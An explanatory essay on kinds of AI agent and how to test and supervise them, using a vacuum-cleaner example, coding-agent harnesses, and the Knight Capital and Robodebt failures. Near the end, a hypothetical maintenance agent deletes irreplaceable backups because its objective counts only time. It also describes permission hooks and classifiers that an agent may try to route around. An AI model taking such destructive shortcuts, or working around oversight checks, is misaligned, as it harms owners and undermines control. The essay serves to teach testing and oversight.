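# How reflex, goal-based and learning agents go wrong, and how to supervise them

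## The kinds of agent and how to tell which one you have

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a thermostat, a program that routes share orders to stock exchanges, and a language model that edits code on someone's computer until the tests pass. Reflex agents match the current situation to a fixed rule, while goal-based agents work out which action will lead to an outcome someone has specified. Either kind may also learn, so that its way of choosing changes with experience. Anyone who has to check an agent before use, supervise it or explain an incident needs to know how it chooses actions and whether it learns, because the failures differ: a rule may be wrong, an agent may reach its goal by means nobody intended, or it may learn something nobody foresaw.

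The usual names for these designs come from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), describes four: the simple reflex agent, the reflex agent that keeps track of the world, the goal-based agent and the utility-based agent. In the third edition, the chapter also gives a general plan for turning any of the four into a learning agent. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, restates the list as five types and argues that "agentic AI" is often just a new label for what the field already called agents.

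### Percepts, actions and the program in between

A percept is the information an agent receives from its sensors or other inputs at one moment, such as a camera frame, a keystroke or the contents of a file. The agent program is the code that takes in the current percept and returns an action. *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes this program from the agent function, which describes the agent from the outside by specifying the action that follows each possible history of percepts. Two quite different programs can have the same function, which causes problems later.

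The chapter's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so only four percepts are possible. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. In principle, a tester could write out its whole function as a table by trying every percept history and noting what the cleaner does. But there are 4^T histories of length T, which is more than a million at ten steps. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that the table would have at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Designers therefore write short programs instead of tables. For the same reason, no series of trials will cover everything an agent might do, so testers have to choose their trials well.

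### The vacuum cleaner, built five ways

A simple reflex agent picks each action by matching the current percept to a condition-action rule, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". It has no memory. In outline the program is this:

```
simple_reflex_agent(percept):
    situation = interpret(percept)
    rule      = first rule whose condition fits situation
    return the action of rule
```

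The interpreting step turns raw input into something a rule can refer to; a camera frame, for instance, becomes "the car in front is braking". The word "first" matters as well, because when two rules fit, their order decides. The vacuum cleaner needs only three rules:

```
dirty square         ->  suck
clean, and on A      ->  move right
clean, and on B      ->  move left
```

Put this cleaner on A with both squares dirty and it sucks, moves right, sucks again, and then shuttles between two clean squares. Whether that is good behaviour depends on the scoring. Suppose the score gives one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. On those terms, according to Russell and Norvig, no other agent can expect to do better. Now charge one point for every movement. The same three rules move the cleaner 998 times in 1,000 steps, when a single move would have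 done. (Without its location sensor, the cleaner can even loop for ever and leave a square dirty.)

The remedy is a reflex agent with internal state, as Lanigan explains in a worked answer to the textbook's exercise on this case. Such an agent still acts by rules, but it applies them to a stored description of the world as well as the current percept. To keep that description up to date, the program needs information about how the world changes by itself and how the agent's actions change it. For the vacuum cleaner, this takes a few lines of code. In chickadee's *make-stateful-agent-program*, a documented Scheme procedure, both squares start as "unknown", the program marks each square it finds clean, and the cleaner stays where it is once both are marked.

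A goal-based agent chooses actions by working out which ones lead to a described outcome. If the cleaner's goal is "both squares clean, machine back on A" and it starts on A with both squares dirty, it can try out sequences in its model of the world before it moves and arrive at suck, right, suck, left, without anyone having written a rule for that order. If the goal lets the machine finish anywhere, it drops the last move. Russell and Norvig give the similar example of an automated taxi. A reflex taxi needs a new set of turning rules for each destination, while a goal-based taxi needs only the new destination. When it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can update its stored information about its brakes, which changes all the behaviour that depends on braking.

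A goal is either met or unmet, and many situations need a finer measure. A utility-based agent gives each possible outcome a score and picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Suppose that, as in one of the textbook's exercises, each clean square has a 10 per cent chance of getting dirty again at every step, and that each move loses one point. The cleaner is waiting on A. Two steps after it last saw B clean, the chance that B is dirty is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. After three steps it is 27 per cent. A freshly cleaned square stays clean for about ten steps on average and so adds about ten points, while the trip there and back loses two. The trip is worth making once the chance of dirt passes 20 per cent, so the cleaner waits two steps and goes to B on the third. This estimate is rough because it ignores what happens on A in the meantime, but the cleaner could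 not make even a rough estimate from the goal "both squares clean" alone. In both designs, the "objective" is the goal or score by which the agent compares possible actions.

A learning agent is one whose way of choosing actions changes with experience and feedback. The plan in *Intelligent Agents* has four parts:

- The performance element picks the actions. It is everything that the designs above counted as the whole agent.
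- The critic compares the results with a fixed standard and reports how well the agent is doing.
- The learning element uses that report to alter the performance element.
- The problem generator proposes actions that look second-best at present but will bring in information.

In the vacuum cleaner, the performance element might be the calculation above, with its assumed 10 per cent. The critic counts clean squares. If B turns out to be dirty far more often than that figure implies, the learning element raises the figure for B, and the cleaner starts going there sooner. The problem generator occasionally sends it to B early to find out how fast the dirt arrives. The outside standard is necessary because percepts don't show whether an outcome is good. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it still needs a standard by which that counts as good. Russell and Norvig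 insist that this standard stay fixed and outside the agent, which must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour.

Learning can be combined with the other designs. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, notes that a reactive agent may run on hand-coded rules or on a learned policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions acquired in training. An agent with a learned policy still acts by reflex, but nobody wrote its reflexes, so whoever checks it has to examine its training as well as its responses.

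### Three questions for an unfamiliar agent

The quickest way to identify an agent's kind is to read its source code and look for a list of rules, a stored goal, or a file that the program both writes and later follows. Often the code is unavailable, or the part that matters is a neural network whose weights are hard to interpret, so the tester has to experiment.

To check whether an agent always responds to the same percept with the same action, a tester can put it in one situation several times, with a different history each time. If the action never varies, the agent may well be a simple reflex agent. If it does vary, the tester first has to rule out chance, since some agents randomise. The textbook recommends trying each sequence many times and estimating the probability of each action. Variation that depends on the history suggests internal state or learning. For example, the cleaner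 with a memory moves right when it finds A clean at the start of a run, but does nothing when it finds A clean at the end.

You can test an agent by blocking its usual route, such as by closing a road, removing a tool or withdrawing a permission, and seeing whether it finds another. A reflex agent tends to stop, repeat itself or carry on as though nothing had happened. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with insects. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. The sphex wasp also follows a fixed plan, though it looks cleverer because each step seems to serve a purpose. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the burrow and continues the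 same plan, even after dozens of such interruptions.

One successful detour proves little, since the designer may have written a rule for that obstacle. Testing several kinds of obstacle is better, especially if the designer is unlikely to have thought of one of them. Another good test is to change the goal. If changing only the line that describes the outcome redirects everything the agent does, the agent is working from an objective.

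Unlike the wasp, a learning agent responds differently to the same input after experience. To test for this, you can record the agent's responses to a fixed set of inputs, let it work for a while, then end the run, clear whatever it was holding for the current task, and present the inputs again. Clearing separates learning from internal state, because the cleaner's marks on A and B vanish at a restart, while a saved estimate of how fast B gets dirty survives. If the responses have changed, you can restore the earlier memory or version to see whether the old responses return. Unchanged responses are evidence only about the trial period, and the maker may install a new version soon after.

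### A coding agent taken apart

A language-model agent is a language model given tools and run in a loop until a task is done. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such systems, most of them built for programming. *Harness Engineering*, their paper, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that manages its tools, memory and permissions. It can be very small. The harness in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, is about 100 lines of Python.

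*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user.

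Each of these requests is stateless, so the harness sends the whole conversation again every time. The agent's internal state is therefore a growing text that the harness keeps, and the same user message at two points in a conversation is not the same percept. A tester who forgets this will get a misleading answer to the question about percepts. When the text reaches its size limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, according to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*.

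The condition-action rules are in the harness. A Codex permission file can hold a rule that allows any command beginning with "git status", which only reports on the state of a project, and other rules that forbid a command or make the harness ask the user. As Barbaste and colleagues point out, a rule can include its own test cases, for instance that "git push" must not match, and the harness checks them when it loads the file. Users can also attach their own commands, called hooks, to fixed points in the loop. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the security of coding agents, explains that hooks give deterministic control because the harness runs them regardless of the model's judgement. A hook is a reflex that can block a tool call before it happens. The goal-seeking model then receives the hook's message in place of a result and can try again with a different call.

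Some permission checks in the harness use a trained model instead of fixed rules. Codex can pass a planned command to a second language-model session for approval, and in Claude Code's auto mode a classifier reviews most actions. Anyone who finds a permission layer therefore has to check which kind it is.

The prompt gives the goal. "Fix the failing tests" names an outcome but no steps. According to Anthropic, Claude might respond by running the tests, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again. The model produces this sequence as it goes, and the result of each step affects the next. A different request to the same program produces a different sequence, just as a new destination gives the taxi a different route.

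This agent learns through training and stored memory. Training fixed the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, before the agent did any work for this user, while stored memory can change from day to day. A new Claude Code session starts without the history of earlier ones, but the harness loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory file where Claude has saved things such as the user's preferences.

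Barbaste and colleagues found that designs differ most in who writes that memory and who reviews it first. Codex extracts material from past sessions in the background, and a sub-agent merges it into the store without anyone's approval. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also extracts material from past sessions but leaves it in an inbox for the user to accept or reject, although its model can edit some memory files directly. Hermes, an open-source agent, limits its memory to two files of 2,200 and 1,375 characters. Mini-SWE-Agent carries no lessons from one session to the next, so the answer to the question about experience depends on which model it runs.

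| Part of the coding agent | What it contributes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and hooks | Condition-action rules | User or administrator, by editing a file |
| Conversation so far | Internal state | The harness, at every step |
| Request in the prompt | Goal | User |
| Model weights | Results of training | The model's developer |
| Memory files | Results of experience in use | The agent, the user, or both |

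### Where the types give out

The types describe how a program is built, but a program of one type can behave like another. In the two-square world with no penalty for movement, the three-rule cleaner and a cleaner that plans how to get the floors clean can take exactly the same actions, so an outside observer could not tell them apart. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that goals need not exist inside the agent. They may only describe the measure the designer uses to judge it, just as a calculator gives good square roots without storing that aim.

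It can be hard to tell which kind of agent a trained neural network is. A network that turns each input into an action in one pass looks like a simple reflex agent, because no line of its code states a goal and it doesn't visibly search through possible plans. But if training favoured whatever reached a certain outcome across many situations, the network may behave as if it had a goal and find its way round obstacles it has never met.

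*Intelligent Agents* reports a theoretical result that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function and tried to maximise its expected value. This is of limited use to a tester, because real networks are not guaranteed to be rational and the result does not reveal what the function is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1971 proposal, which Botti summarises, is more useful. Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires where doing so explains and predicts its behaviour. A thermostat can be described this way, though talk of its desires adds nothing to the rule it follows. For a network, the description can help a tester predict what will happen after closing off the route the network has always used. A tester who describes the network in terms of goals would expect it to take a detour, while one who describes it in terms of reflexes would expect it to stall.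 An agent that takes the detour needs the tests for goal-based agents, whatever its code looks like.

### Sorting failures by what must change

It is more useful to classify each failure than to label the whole agent, because one system can combine reflex, goal-based and learned decisions, and a single label won't show which of them caused a failure. Each failure can be classified by what someone must change to stop it: a rule, an objective, or what the agent learned and how it learned it.

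The vacuum cleaner that keeps moving back and forth, losing a point with each move, has a fault in its rules, and a rule that consults memory fixes it. Suppose instead that the score counts dirt collected, and the cleaner empties its bag on the floor to collect the same dirt again. A rule against emptying the bag would stop that trick, but the fault is in the objective, because the score would still reward any other way of finding dirt to collect. Or suppose the cleaner spent a month in an empty house and learned that B never gets dirty. Resetting the estimate works until the next empty month. A lasting fix has to change how the cleaner learns, perhaps by sending it to B at intervals whatever its estimate.

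As the emptied bag shows, more than one change may stop the observed event. The change that also keeps the failure from coming back in another form shows where the failure belongs. A quick block may still be useful in the meantime.

Applying the rule to a language-model agent means changing one part and keeping the others fixed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, a coding harness, using the same model and the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The share of bugs solved showed no statistically significant improvement over the releases, while the later ones used nearly twice as much computation and made nearly twice as many tool calls. Because the model had not changed, retraining it would not have addressed the cause of any decline, though people usually blame the model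 when their coding agent gets worse after an update. Drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that selects the text it receives. Every concrete case of decline in the study had passed the project's own automated checks.

That is one harness, and the parts can't always be separated. Ben Sghaier and colleagues mention that some developers reportedly train their models for use with a particular harness. The fault may then lie in the fit between the two, and changing either could fix it. Nowaczyk observes something similar in systems that combine fast reactive layers with slower planning ones. These systems usually fail because the layers coordinate poorly, for example when it is unclear which layer has authority, and less often because of either layer alone. The rule for handing over control has to change, so the failure counts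 as a fault in the rules even if each layer did what its designer wanted.

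## Checking the rules of a reflex agent

A reflex agent with a wrong rule applies it every time the rule's condition is met. A clerk who noticed he was posting the same cheque for the hundredth time would ask someone about it, but a program stops to ask only if someone has written a rule that makes it stop. The harm from a bad rule depends less on how foolish the rule is than on how often its condition is met and how long the agent runs before someone stops it.

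Unless a reflex agent was trained, a person can read its whole list of rules before it acts and look for a few recognisable kinds of mistake.

### How a rule goes wrong

Sometimes a rule's action is sensible but its condition is wrong. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor gives a reading from 0 to 100, and the rule counts anything above 5 as dirt. A patterned carpet that reads 8 will keep the cleaner in one place, sucking, until the battery runs out. That mistake is easy to see. It is harder to spot a condition that tests a measurement related to what the designer wants to know, because the rule looks fine as long as the two usually agree.

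A missing case is a situation that the rules don't cover, often because the designer assumed it would never arise. On 12 June 2025, a Google program called Service Control, which checks quotas, began crashing around the world. Google's incident report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), traces the crashes to a new policy with some fields left blank by mistake. The program couldn't handle blank fields properly, so it crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Google had released the code region by region as a precaution, but no policy during that release triggered the faulty part. The policy with the blanks then reached every region within seconds, so the gradual release gave no protection.

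In December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found a missing case in the killswitch its engineers used to quickly disable misbehaving rules. The engineers had used it several times before, and they followed the standard procedure this time. But according to Cloudflare, nobody had ever applied it to a rule whose action was "execute", meaning "run this other set of rules". The program correctly skipped the rule, then hit a bug. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* reports that this caused error pages across the company's network. A command that switches rules off is itself a rule, and it needs testing on every kind of rule it might have to switch off.

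Two rules can also conflict. Suppose someone gives the cleaner a battery gauge and adds a fourth rule, "battery low -> return to dock", at the bottom of the list. The program uses the first rule that fits, and the three old rules already cover every combination of dirt and location, so the new rule never runs.

| Square | Battery | Rules that fit | What the cleaner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | Fine | Suck | Sucks |
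| Dirty | Low | Suck; return to dock | Sucks |
| Clean | Fine | Move to the other square | Moves |
| Clean | Low | Move to the other square; return to dock | Moves |

Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the two can conflict. Putting the new one at the top gives the battery priority, so the cleaner will leave dirt behind whenever its charge is low. The owner would probably accept that, but somebody has to decide. The order of several hundred rules involves many such decisions, and some may have been made by accident, because of when each rule was added.

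A rule can also depend on a fact that the agent cannot perceive. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of an automated taxi, which must brake when the car in front does. On some older cars, a single video frame does not show whether a red light is a brake light or an ordinary tail light. A taxi that reacts to one frame at a time will either brake constantly behind such a car or never brake. Keeping the previous frame would solve this, because the taxi could then detect the lights coming on. Nowaczyk lists a related failure, which occurs when the agent's actions take time to have an effect. For example, a heating controller cannot perceive heat that is on its way. If it opens the valve and finds the room still cold ten seconds later, it will open the valve further, and the room will end up very hot.

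A correct rule can also go wrong later because something around it changes. An earlier Cloudflare outage, in November 2025, began with a change to database permissions, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Such errors are easy to miss because people tend to test what they have just edited, and nobody has edited the rule. After both outages, Cloudflare reported repairs that included safer procedures for changing configuration, the settings that a program reads while it runs. Testers can guard against such errors by listing what each rule relies on (a database, a file format, a counter in another program) and testing the rule again when any of those change.

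### The cleaner that doesn't know where it is

The vacuum cleaner shows how much trouble one missing percept can cause. Without its location sensor it has only two percepts, "dirty" and "clean". The rule for dirt still works. For a clean square the designer has to pick a single move, say left:

```
dirty  ->  suck
clean  ->  move left
```

If this cleaner starts on A, the left-hand square, and B is dirty, it sucks up any dirt on A and then tries to move left. There is nothing further left, so it stays on A, perceives "clean" and tries to move left again, for ever. If the designer picks right instead, the cleaner gets stuck on B in the same way.

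A few trials could easily miss the fault. There are eight possible starting states, since the cleaner may be on either square and each square may be dirty or clean. The left-moving cleaner fails in only two of them, when it starts on A and B is dirty, so a tester who always started it on B would never see it fail.

Tossing a coin gets the cleaner out of the loop. Whenever it perceives "clean", it moves left or right at random, so each try has a one in two chance of taking it to the other square. Let E be the average number of tries it needs. It always makes the first try, and half the time that try fails, leaving an average of E more. So E = 1 + E/2, which gives E = 2. The chance of still being stuck halves with every toss but never reaches zero. About once in a thousand runs (1 in 1,024), the first ten tosses all fail.

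Russell and Norvig call randomising a useful trick for simple reflex agents, but say a more sophisticated agent can usually do much better without it. Here the cleaner only needs to remember its last move, so that it can alternate between left and right. Suppose it tries left first. If it starts on B, this takes it to A. If it starts on A, the move does nothing, and it then goes right to B. It always reaches the other square within two moves.

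Even when no trial starts from a position that causes a loop, the loop can be detected in the log of the agent at work, because the same percept and action repeat with no change in the result. A short program can search for such repeats without any information about the agent's purpose.

### Checking a set of rules

The first step is to list every condition that the rules mention and count the possible combinations. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the count. Two conditions make 4 cases, as in the original cleaner, ten make 1,024, and twenty make 1,048,576. A computer can run a million cases quickly, but somebody has to work out the right action for each. At a minute per case, that would take one person about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine working years.

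Software can search the million cases for any that fit no rule, or that fit two rules with different actions, and pass only those to a person. The tester can also cross out impossible combinations, such as a cleaner being on A and B at once, provided something guarantees that they can't occur. A combination nobody intended can still occur, as the policy with blank fields did at Google.

When the list is still too long, one compromise is to cover every pair of conditions. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of yes and no, which makes 760 combinations. Each test case covers 190 of them, and eight well-chosen cases can cover all 760. These tests can miss a mistake that appears only when three conditions hold together.

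The next step is to test each condition at its edges. For a rule that sends payments above $10,000 to a person for approval, the test amounts should include $9,999.99, $10,000.00 and $10,000.01, as well as zero, a negative amount, a blank, and an amount in another currency. Another test should send ten payments of $9,999 to the same account within a minute, because a limit on single payments does not limit their total. Conditions that involve time have edges too, such as the minute a market opens or the last day of a tax year.

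The tester should then look for unused rules that some input could still trigger. If the agent records which rule produced each action, the tester can check a few weeks of records for rules that have not fired, then try to construct an input that would trigger each one. If no such input exists, the rule may be harmless clutter, or it may be an important rule that other rules block, like the one that should have sent the cleaner to its dock. If such an input exists, the owner should either delete the rule or test it as thoroughly as a new one. The tester should also check the switches and settings that activate old code, in case someone has since given one of them a new meaning.

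The last check is to compare the agent's output with its input. In many systems, some quantity should balance. A program with an order for 500 shares should not buy 700, and a payroll program for 300 employees should not make 301 monthly payments. Because this check can be written without understanding the agent's rules, it can catch mistakes that nobody thought to look for. It can also keep running while the agent is in use. But it should be a separate program that keeps its own count, since otherwise a fault in the agent's count would make the check wrong too.

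### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to stock exchanges and other trading venues. On 1 August 2012 a fault in the router cost the company more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the causes back nine years.

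The router had a function called Power Peg, which sent out child orders while a counter added up the shares already traded for each parent order. When the total reached the size of the parent order, the function stopped. Knight gave up using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still be called. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was full, but nobody tested for this.

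In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To switch it on, they reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. This would have been safe if the old code had been removed from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed the mistake. The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

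Knight had a warning that morning. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, and sent child orders in rapid sequence for every parent order it received, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass this information to the router. In simplified form, the rules had changed like this:

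```
with the count:      order not yet full  ->  send another child order
                     order full          ->  stop

without the count:   order received      ->  send another child order, and repeat
```

Power Peg was a reflex agent with internal state while its counter was connected. After Knight cut off the count, Power Peg had no memory and kept repeating its action, much like the cleaner that keeps trying to move left. Each repetition could buy or sell real shares.

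In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. That is about 1,480 executions a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Each execution was for roughly 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single trade would probably have let most of them through. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. Knight eventually lost about $10 million on these positions for each minute the router had been running. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

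Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so a limit that could block orders would have done so within about a second. But Knight had not linked this limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's price control stopped orders from straying more than 9.5 per cent from the best quote in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. Testing the control around the opening might have revealed this gap.

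Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In an attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and the flag on incoming orders activated it, so they began to misfire in the same way as the eighth. A system that is rolled back, or returned to an earlier version, still has to handle the inputs arriving now, so a rollback can do harm even though it usually seems the cautious choice. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trades without anyone having to know the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

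Listing the conditions would probably have helped least of the checks on a set of rules, because the written rules gave the flag a single meaning and the failure required the flag, the old code on a server and the missing count together. A search for unused code that could still run would have found Power Peg at any time in those nine years. The SEC adds that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the missing count, and that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server. Even with all those mistakes, a separate program comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it could have shown the problem almost at once, but Knight had no such control.

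The company had had a smaller accident the previous October. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery, one trading desk kept using the test data by mistake on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million on its automated price quotes. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty under its market access rule, it criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier events.

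### Robodebt, a rule that was wrong from the start

Unlike Knight's router, the main rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended, but the rule itself was wrong. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), published its report in July of that year.

The rule took a person's annual income from tax office records and divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out, the system then compared each fortnight's share with what the person had declared at the time. If the share was higher, the system prompted the person to explain. If the person did not show that the declared figure was right, the department demanded money back. In many cases the system spread the income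 evenly over the employment dates the employer had given, instead of over the full year.

Australian law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. According to the commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, the benefits were meant to support people in periods of real need, so someone who earned little or nothing in a given fortnight was supposed to get help in that fortnight. A yearly average doesn't show how much someone earned in each fortnight, which is the information the law requires.

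Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the year as A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She claims benefits only after losing the job, and truthfully declares an income of zero each time. For each of those 13 fortnights, the system treats her as having failed to declare A$1,000. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to nothing. The system then calculates a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty brings it to A$7,150, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the first half of the year, but she was not claiming then, so this does not reduce the false debt.

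Comparing the output total with the input total would not have caught this error. Twenty-six fortnights at A$1,000 add up to A$26,000, the amount the tax office recorded, even though the money is in the wrong fortnights. A tester would have needed to check individual fortnights against payslips or some other record that did not come from the averaging.

People with irregular work were the most exposed to averaging errors. The expert who reported on averaging to the Royal Commission wrote on the policy site Austaxpolicy that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. He singled out students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) describes several cases from his investigation as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. One woman had left an employer in November 2010, but the tax office's records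 showed her working there for the whole financial year. The system averaged her pay over that year and produced a debt of A$5,874.53, which the department later reduced to zero. A casual security guard said he had claimed only for periods when he had no work. He confirmed the tax office's annual figure online because it was correct, and the system averaged it into a debt of A$3,777.43. That debt was also reduced to zero after he gave more details of his employment. Glenn notes that averaging worked in some people's favour, but that the department had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low.

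For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers picked the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, examined each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the rule's condition hardly changed, but its action did. A discrepancy that had been a reason to investigate was now enough to create a debt unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes for work done five years earlier. From September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files that officers had reviewed in a year.

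Averaging was the usual outcome, though one of the government's lawyers later defended it as a last resort for people who had a chance to provide their real income and did not. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people in the online scheme, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging, according to department figures cited by the Royal Commission. The department could have expected this from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact at all, partly because many letters went to old addresses. Any set of rules is likely to contain a fallback that applies when no better information arrives. A tester should measure how often it is used before deciding how carefully to examine it.

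Glenn's investigation shows how a competent check can miss a fault like this. After examining the scheme's business rules, he was satisfied that its debts were accurate, given the information the department had at the time. In effect, he found that the system followed its rules, which it mostly did. Machine-checked proof that the software met its specification would also have missed the fault, because the specification included the averaging. Glenn did suggest testing a sizeable sample of the debts, including those of people who had never replied. Comparing such a sample with payslips would have tested the rule against the facts. His report also found the scheme consistent with the law, and the system, which the department had paused for improvements, resumed. It ran until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that aspects of the averaging did not comply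 with the legislation.

In 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy had warned it that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated. A tester who works only from documents the owner supplies can't guard against being misled in this way, so it helps to independently read the law, or whatever else the rule is supposed to follow.

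Robodebt was a fault in a rule by the test of what must change, because using actual fortnightly earnings would have stopped these false debts. That change would probably also have removed much of the expected saving. The government had hoped to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, most of it from this one. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement shares A$475 million among about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. Some of the scheme's victims went without food, and some died by suicide.

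According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the system "extremely rigid" because its rules would stay in place until people changed them. Among its 57 recommendations, the Commission proposed that when the government automates decisions, it should make the business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also proposed a body with the power to audit the technical workings and fairness of such systems. A welfare lawyer might be a better reviewer than a programmer for a rule like Robodebt's. The lawyer could have found the fault from a one-page description of the averaging, and so could many people who had lived on casual shifts.

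## Checking the objective of a goal-based agent

Robodebt's averaging rule fits on one page, and a good reader could have found the mistake there. A goal-based agent has no written rule like this to check, because it works out its actions afresh for each task. Before it runs, a reviewer can read only its objective and try to predict which plans would rank highest under it. Even if the goal is reasonable and the planner makes no mistakes, the top-ranked plan can still be one the owner would never have allowed.

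### The cheapest plan wins

A goal-based agent that knows several ways to reach its goal chooses between them roughly like this:

```
p* = the plan p with the lowest c(M(p)),
     among all plans p for which M(p) meets the goal G
```

M is the agent's model of the world, and M(p) is what the model predicts will happen if the agent carries out plan p. The cost c covers whatever the agent counts against a plan, such as time or money. The formula accounts for harm only if someone writes it into G or c. If two plans reach the goal, and one is a second faster but ruins something that G and c both leave out, the agent picks the faster one, and a better planner would only find that plan sooner.

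Suppose an agent looks after a server whose disk is nearly full. Its goal is to free 50 gigabytes, it favors plans that take fewer minutes, and it has three plans that would each free enough space.

| Plan | Minutes | Irreplaceable files lost | Cost on time alone | Cost at 0.2 minutes per lost file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the logs | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Delete old backups | 1 | 200 | 1 | 41 |
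| Ask the owner what can go | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If the objective counts only time, the agent deletes the backups. If it also adds a penalty of w minutes for each lost file, deletion totals 1 + 200w minutes and asking totals 30, so the agent asks once w is above 29/200, or 0.145 minutes. That is less than nine seconds per file, far below what most owners would say an irreplaceable file was worth.

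The agent will still delete files when the total penalty is less than the time it saves. At 0.2 minutes per file, it would delete 144 files to avoid a 30-minute wait. The penalty would have to be more than 29 minutes per file to stop it from deleting even one.

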